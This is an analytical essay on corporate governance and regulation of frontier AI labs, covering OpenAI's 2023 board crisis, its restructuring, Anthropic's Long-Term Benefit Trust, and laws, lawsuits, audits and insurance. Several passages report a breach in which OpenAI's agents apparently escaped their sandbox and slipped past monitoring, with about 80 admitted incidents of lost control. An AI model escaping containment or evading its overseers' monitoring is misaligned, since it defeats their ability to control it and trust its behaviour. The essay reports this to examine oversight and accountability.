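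On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors (Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as the board's chair, and he resigned the same day.

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back.

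Money was probably not the only reason they signed. Many staff were loyal to Altman, and the board had given them no detailed explanation. McCauley testified that the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

Microsoft's offer was credible because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to OpenAI's technology. Semafor reported at the time that Microsoft had handed over only a fraction of the money it had promised, so it could also put OpenAI under financial pressure. Other investors pressed for Altman's return, and some considered suing.

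None of these people could outvote the directors. But if the directors had held firm, they would have controlled a company with almost no staff, while its former employees built the same kind of models at Microsoft. The New York Times reported that Toner told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. That would make sense if the dangerous work stopped, but most of it would have moved to Microsoft, which has ordinary shareholders and no non-profit in charge.

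Sutskever changed sides and signed the staff letter. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Late on 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return and that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board.

### Was Altman dismissed over safety?

Boards and ownership structures only partly protect safety from investors. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's removal but a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, said the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety.

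The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that a loss of trust had led to Altman's dismissal, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not. Altman denied being dishonest but also testified that there was "a breakdown of trust between me and the board", as quoted by KTVU.

Still, the directors also distrusted what Altman told them about safety, including whether models needed a review. McCauley also testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". It seems most plausible that the directors dismissed Altman because they didn't think they could oversee him, and that safety was one of the main reasons they thought oversight mattered.

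This means the crisis isn't an example of investors forcing through a launch that directors thought unsafe. But it does show that staff and funders could reverse the board's most important decision, and they could presumably have done the same if the directors had acted purely on safety grounds.

The crisis also changed who was on the board. Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee, testified that she had worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". OpenAI has since added directors with such experience. Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August 2024, and Paul Christiano joined the non-profit's board two years later.

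### OpenAI becomes a public benefit corporation

Investors wanted a more conventional company. SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion, but could halve that if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI had planned for the non-profit to give up control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is registered. The attorneys general enforce charity law, and OpenAI needed them not to object to the restructuring.

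The conversion took place on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation. Microsoft got about 27%, and staff and other investors got the rest. Investors' returns no longer have a cap. But the foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and the attorneys general set several conditions:

- When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
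- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can demand extra safeguards or stop a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must be people who don't sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general about major changes to its governance in advance.

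As written, the rule about safety decisions is stricter than the balancing duty of Anthropic's directors, but it leaves open who decides what counts as a safety question. One director might see a choice to launch in May instead of August as a safety decision, while another might see it as ordinary business.

The committee's power to stop a release is probably easier to use than the old board's power to dismiss Altman. Staff whose model comes out two months late still have their jobs, shares and boss, so they have much less reason to leave. Altman also testified that Microsoft can commercialise OpenAI's technology only to the extent that OpenAI does. If he is right, Microsoft couldn't simply sell a model that the committee had blocked.

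Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever blocked a release. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025, citing confidentiality. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 doesn't show that it has, since OpenAI's executives could have made that decision themselves. Kolter testified at the trial that, in his experience, OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety. He sees evidence that outsiders don't, but he was also vouching for a process he helps to oversee.

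The foundation also has a financial interest. OpenAI's lawyers valued the foundation's assets at roughly $200 billion, presumably mostly in OpenAI shares. If a long delay cut the share price by a tenth, the foundation would have up to $20 billion less for its charitable work. Its directors could sincerely see that as a loss to humanity, and they would have to weigh it against a risk that is much harder to quantify.

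David Schizer, an expert on non-profits whom Musk's lawyers hired, testified that OpenAI's non-profit foundation had given away significant value in a 2023 deal with Microsoft and in the 2025 conversion, without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether there was any part of its mission that the foundation couldn't afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more money. Neither addressed whether the foundation would stop a launch.

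### What the jury decided in Musk v. Altman

Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He claimed breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and sought Altman's removal and about $150 billion in damages.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The time limit was two or three years, depending on the claim, and he had sued in August 2024. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had known about and supported plans for a for-profit arm long before then. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

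Musk's claims were about what OpenAI owed to a charity and its donors, so a win for either side would not have been a ruling on whether OpenAI's models were safe. The verdict also doesn't establish that OpenAI kept its promises. The jurors could have reached it even if they believed everything McCauley and Mira Murati said about Altman.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A duty to balance profit with a public purpose gives limited protection if shareholders choose the directors who do the balancing. Anthropic created a trust to address this problem. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company promised that the trust would have five members with no financial stake in Anthropic, who would gradually gain the power to choose a majority of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes adding the trust, with its special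 class of shares, as the company's main innovation.

Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, the seven seats on its board work like this:

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone |
| Three | Shareholders, with the seven founders casting 50.1% of the votes |
| One | The trust, if the board's nominating committee agrees |

According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the last board seat matters most, and Anthropic expects its founders to control the nominating committee. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts companies controlled by one person or group, including Anthropic.

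In a dispute, then, the trust and the founders could each rely on three directors, and neither could fill the seventh seat without the other, so it might stay empty. A pseudonymous writer, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that one of the trust's four seats was vacant from a director's resignation in May until at least 7 October. For about five months, the trust therefore lacked the majority it was entitled to, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had the casting vote under the charter at that time. There may have been good reasons for the slow search, but the trustees couldn't use their majority as a check until they filled the seat.

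The trustees also have no direct control over the company's work. When Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, became a trustee, Anthropic called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article in the Swiss magazine Bilanz, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. The clearest example is a special case in Anthropic's safety policy where a release needs the trust's approval. In most other cases, the trustees would have to persuade directors or replace them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees might not be able to remove a majority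 of the directors.

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other three trustees in October as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. One seat was vacant. All four trustees are accomplished, but none is mainly known for AI safety research. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, was a trustee until 2024.

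### What Anthropic tells its investors

In a passage Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic warns investors that holders of ordinary shares generally can't affect any shareholder vote or board election, "regardless of how they vote". On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic also tells investors that it has a duty to balance their interests against other interests.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may give up some profit. Gadinis illustrated this with Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered whether he was the right owner as well as the price. Similarly, Anthropic's directors could delay a profitable model because it was dangerous.

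Directors are allowed to put safety ahead of profit, but they aren't required to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for failing to balance the two, so someone harmed by a model couldn't sue on those grounds. Courts also give directors wide discretion. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic still won't slow its frontier work alone.

Anthropic also has wide freedom to judge its own success. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures progress against five goals that the company wrote itself, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with a commentary from the trust. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

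### Who could change or remove the trust?

Outside investors probably can't remove the trust, but insiders may be able to overrule it. In 2023, Anthropic said that large enough majorities of its shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Loops found no such override in the company's charter before the listing and guessed that it was in the trust agreement, which was then secret. Anthropic has since published that agreement alongside its prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

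Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees get a separate class of shares for voting on a limited set of matters. These shares have no financial value, and Rijo reports that employees lose them if they join a competitor.

There is a decent argument for an override. Trustees choose their own successors and can serve any number of one-year terms (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). If they became incompetent or started to pursue some other cause, somebody would need a way to stop them. But the trust is supposed to check the decisions of founders and employees, who have much of their wealth in Anthropic's shares. If the trustees wanted a year's delay that would halve the share price, the founders and employees would be poor judges of whether the trustees were still doing their job.

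The founders' own control is hard to remove. They vote through a single jointly owned share, and any four of the seven can decide how to use it (Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of ordinary shareholders. The share lapses only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, but doing so won't weaken their control of the share. Rijo found that Amodei also votes the shares of two charities.

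*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, by The Information, reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. The votes should do that well, allowing the founders to delay a model even if investors object. The outcome is much less certain if the founders want to launch a model and the trustees object.

### Investors without votes

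Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to Zinner, and neither stake carries a vote on general matters. But both companies also sell Anthropic computing power, and Rijo found in the contracts that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A long safety pause might cause Anthropic to miss such a target. The company blacked out the figures, so outsiders can't tell how long a pause would have to last for that to happen. Zinner notes that there is no evidence of a supplier using its contract rights to pressure Anthropic.

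The listing made Anthropic less dependent on such funding. It expects to raise about $117 billion after costs, and shareholders who dislike a delay can sell their shares to other investors but can't withdraw that money from the company. However, $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the 12 months after September. Anthropic could act against its investors' wishes for a while, though probably not for several years.

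### What a structure needs to hold

OpenAI's directors had the legal power they needed in 2023, but they had too little information and couldn't stop the staff and funders from leaving. The newer structures are better in some of these respects, as the table shows.

| What it needs | OpenAI's board, 2023 | OpenAI's foundation, 2026 | Anthropic's trust, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Could dismiss the chief executive | Can replace directors and stop a release | Fills three of seven seats alone |
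| Information | Directors doubted what Altman told them | The safety committee's chair attends company board meetings | Receives Risk Reports, usually after a decision |
| Willingness | Acted, then backed down | No known use of its power to stop a release | No known clash with the founders |
| People who stay | Nearly all the staff threatened to leave | Untested | Staff untested; cash already in the bank |

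Outsiders can't easily tell whether a trust is willing to oppose the founders. A trust that never visibly clashes with them may agree with them, settle disagreements privately or avoid fights it expects to lose. Its appointments give a little evidence, and the months with an empty seat don't suggest that it felt much urgency.

Staff departures are the hardest thing for a governance structure to guard against, because California doesn't enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. OpenAI's staff also have much more at stake than they did in 2023. Joshua Achiam, then its chief futurist, testified that his shares were worth more than $50 million. Directors who plan to block something important would do well to gather written evidence first and give the staff their reasons on the same day, which OpenAI's board didn't do. Even that might not be enough if another company is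 ready to hire everyone. The staff's threat to leave in 2023 worked because they could have continued their work at Microsoft, where the board's rules didn't apply. If the law had held Microsoft to the same safety rules as OpenAI, the staff could still have left, but their work would have remained subject to those rules.

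## What do laws, courts and outside auditors add?

A law can hold rival companies to the same safety rules, which no board or trust can do. But by December 2026, most laws on frontier AI specified what companies had to publish and report, and left them to decide how safe a model had to be. Courts and auditors can examine more closely how a company makes its decisions, but lawsuits usually start after the harm has happened, and auditors still need the company's permission.

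The manager in charge of Heron, the imaginary model, has a launch date of 1 June and a biology trial that needs another month. A law, lawsuit or audit helps here if it makes the manager more likely to wait for the trial to finish.

### California: following your own rules

California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it, so a six-week delay like the one after Grok 4's launch would now probably break the law. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They can choose "another reasonable schedule" instead, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

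If Heron's framework promises a trial of the final version, the manager now has a legal reason to wait, which a vague framework would not provide. A California State Assembly analysis of an early draft noted that the bill set no particular standards for companies' plans. A company therefore takes a greater legal risk by making a precise promise than a vague one. It can also loosen its framework a week before a launch, because the law gives it 30 days to publish the change and the reasons for it.

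OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.3-Codex was an early test of California's SB 53. The Midas Project said OpenAI had broken the law by launching the model without the disputed safeguard. California doesn't appear to have fined anyone under the law so far.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Lawmakers had lowered the maximum from $10 million, according to a later analysis by the California State Assembly, and had dropped a plan for yearly outside audits starting in 2030.

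### The break-in that didn't count

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Mayer Brown (2025)). A state official told legislators in August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

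Most incident categories in California's AI law require that someone has died or been harmed. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Any incident reports that companies file go to the state, not the public. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

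People can learn from near misses before anyone gets hurt. American pilots have been able to report theirs confidentially to NASA since 1976. SB 53 collects little information about near misses, and the public learned about the Hugging Face breach because the two companies chose to disclose it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policies, while waiting leaves people exposed. The best argument for starting with disclosure is that it gives legislators evidence they can use to write better rules later. This is sensible, but only if the law captures the evidence that matters.

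OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). OpenAI's proposed definition covered conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information, so it wouldn't cover an agent that only disabled OpenAI's own monitoring.

Governor Gavin Newsom went further in September and ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If those standards specify particular tests, they will do more than SB 53 to stop a manager from dropping a test.

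### New York and Europe

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, the RAISE Act, which would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to drop the ban and bring the bill closer to SB 53. As a result, Heron's manager mainly has to follow the company's own framework, rather than decide whether the model is too dangerous to launch, as the original bill would have required.

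| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
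| Known fines | None | Not yet possible | None |

A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of revenue, so Heron's manager would have to take it seriously. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it. Under the safety and security chapter, before releasing a model, a company normally sends the EU's AI Office a written case that the model's risks are acceptable, but it doesn't need the office's approval to launch.

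The code goes further than the American laws in assigning responsibility for risk inside a company. Under it, a board-level committee oversees the most serious risks, and executives in research or product development take responsibility for the risks they create. Another executive must monitor how the company handles those risks, and can't also be in charge of research or products.

This is close to the separation that the Columbia investigators wanted, and some companies' arrangements seem hard to reconcile with it. OpenAI's head of safety reports to a research executive, and Anthropic gave the job of Responsible Scaling Officer to its chief science officer. However, both companies may have assigned the code's monitoring role to someone else.

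The code also asks for enough staff, money and computing power to manage risks, which would have been relevant to OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, staff who can challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys in which they feel comfortable raising concerns. It is much easier for officials to check whether a company ran a survey than whether its staff answered honestly.

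Companies may fill in forms instead of thinking about risk. BP's response plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico, which its regulator had approved before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, listed walruses among the local wildlife, although none live there. The plan met a legal requirement, but evidently nobody had read it as a description of what they would do. An AI company could likewise submit a long risk report that it finished after deciding to launch. Officials should therefore question the people who made the decision as well as read the report.

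### Washington's unwritten rules

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that proposed a "voluntary framework" for giving the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. The order stated that it did not create a licensing system, and Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

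But the government was soon deciding which models companies could sell. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw that model and the related Mythos 5. Giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, so these controls can apply to a chatbot that anyone can use. The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners". Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

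Under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called the result an involuntary licensing system in all but name. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reached much the same conclusion. The administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August but kept it secret (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

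A required 30-day wait between giving the government a finished model and launching it could help Heron's testers more than SB 53 does. To launch on 1 June, Heron would have to hand over the model by 2 May, and its own staff could run the biology trial on the same version during the wait. A late training run couldn't then cut into their testing time. But this works only if the company hands over the final version and the government takes the full 30 days.

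Export controls took two leading models off the market for nearly three weeks, which no state law has done. They do much less to improve safety culture, because a manager can't prepare for a test nobody has published. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, calling the system "opaque, almost vibes-based". Under such a system, a company may gain more from good relations with officials than from another month of testing.

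Governments also have their own reasons to stop or hurry a release. The administration had already told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in a dispute over surveillance and weapons. There is no evidence that this dispute caused the June withdrawal, but outsiders can't rule it out while the criteria are secret. Stratfor warned that limits on American models could help Chinese competitors, and an official who shares that worry might press a company to launch early.

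### What a lawsuit can change

A lawsuit can lead a company to change a product long before a verdict. The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's death, and within five weeks the company had introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that he was "encouraged" by the company's response (Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)).

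Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging that they concealed ChatGPT's risks and suppressed internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In September the state asked the court to block OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. The request evidently didn't stop OpenAI, which resumed training on 1 October and launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Before a trial, judges usually grant such orders only if the side asking is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair.

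California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. The suit relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

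OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a fair point about the models' behaviour, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI monitored them poorly.

The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of the roughly 80 incidents in which OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents, the penalties would total only about $400,000. But courts can count misleading statements separately. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. An order to change its practices could cost OpenAI more than the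 penalties.

The investigation has already produced information that SB 53 didn't. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. The state complains that OpenAI otherwise answered its subpoenas mostly with published material and redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, a judge can order the company to hand over more.

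To prove its claim about culture, California will need emails, minutes and testimony about what managers knew and why they carried on. A manager who expects a court to read such messages may think harder before cancelling a biology trial. But the same prospect may lead company lawyers to discourage staff from writing down concerns that safety reviewers need to see.

### What an auditor would see

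An auditor could look at the same material before anything went wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors see how a company trains its models and divides its computing power, read its governance records and interview staff. They could then establish whether a safety team got the chips it was promised, or how often leaders overrode a review board. The proposal has four levels of assurance:

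- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information and a view of risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- **Level 3** would require auditors to take still less on trust, but isn't yet feasible.
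- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

Findings would expire when the facts behind them changed. An audit approving Heron's April version would lapse if later training changed the model significantly.

A company that sets the terms of an outside review can exclude important questions, as OpenAI did when METR and Redwood Research reviewed the Hugging Face breach. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The reviewers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Their findings about the agents' behaviour were valuable, but the review left out most of what outsiders would want to know about OpenAI's safety culture.

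Auditors also have a reason to be lenient with whoever pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent checks found that 59% did.

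For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Auditing an AI company takes more judgement than measuring smoke, so auditors probably have more room to please the client.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies disclose payments to auditors, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a body that can discipline auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay them. Experts are scarce. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers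 has joined OpenAI.

In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors. One sets criteria for independent verification organisations, and the other requires the state to set up a register of auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing certain audits after that (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). These laws may improve the quality of audits, but SB 53 still doesn't require Heron's developer to be audited.

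### When an insurer can act as a regulator

Insurance can make a company more careless, because somebody else pays for its accidents. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when insurers do enough to prevent losses. They can inspect customers, charge careless ones more, or refuse to cover anyone who skips a precaution. But insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information.

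Suppose an insurer covers Heron for $100 billion of catastrophic damage. If the biology trial goes well, the insurer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying out each year, so its expected cost is $100 million. Without the trial, it assumes 1 in 500 and charges $200 million, so skipping the trial costs the company an extra $100 million. A company of Anthropic's size has revenue of more than $5 billion a month. If launching Heron a month early raised that month's revenue by 2%, the extra income would roughly cover the increase in the premium.

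The insurer would have more influence if it could refuse to cover Heron until the trial was complete and the law barred uninsured launches. Trout's proposed requirement would encourage the leading developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. A company couldn't meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insured only its parent.

Members of a mutual insurer would share the cost of one another's disasters, so they would have a reason to insist on inspections. But the insurer would have no past AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and would depend on the same uncertain tests as everyone else.

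### Which of these reach safety culture?

| Instrument | What it could do to Heron's launch | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Make a precise promise to run the trial enforceable | Mostly documents |
| EU Code of Practice | Require a written case for release and an independent executive to monitor risks | Documents, jobs and some incentives |
| Federal access before release | Hold the final version for up to 30 days | The schedule |
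| Export controls | Take Heron off sale | The product, without explaining what to fix |
| Lawsuits | Expose the reasons for skipping the trial | Culture, usually after the harm |
| Audits | Tell the board that the trial used the wrong version | Culture, if the company can't limit the questions |
| Insurance | Raise the price of skipping the trial | Financial incentives |

### Rules that bind only some rivals

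The cooperation example shows how a penalty could help. Good intentions weren't enough there because a company got 12 for cutting corners against a careful rival and only 10 if it was careful too. A guaranteed penalty of 3 for cutting corners reduces the 12 to 9, which is less than 10. If both companies cut corners, the penalty reduces each one's payoff from 4 to 1, which is less than the 2 a careful company gets against a careless rival. Each company then does better by being careful, whatever the other does. If regulators catch only one offender in ten, the penalty has to be 30 to have the same effect.

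If the law binds only one company, the other still gains by cutting corners. The company that obeys the law gets 2, instead of the 4 it would get if both were free to cut corners. Regulated companies therefore have a good reason to want their rivals regulated too. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that the leaders' pauses would spread: "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

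A national law would close some of the gaps between states and spare companies from following several sets of rules. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's audit laws partly because they could make state rules more fragmented. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to discourage state AI rules that conflicted with his lighter approach and to work with Congress on a national framework, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Almost a year later, a broad AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still waiting in Congress (Barmann (2026), *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). Such a law could cover a Chinese company that sells access to its models in the United States, but would do little about one that puts a model's weights online for anyone to download.
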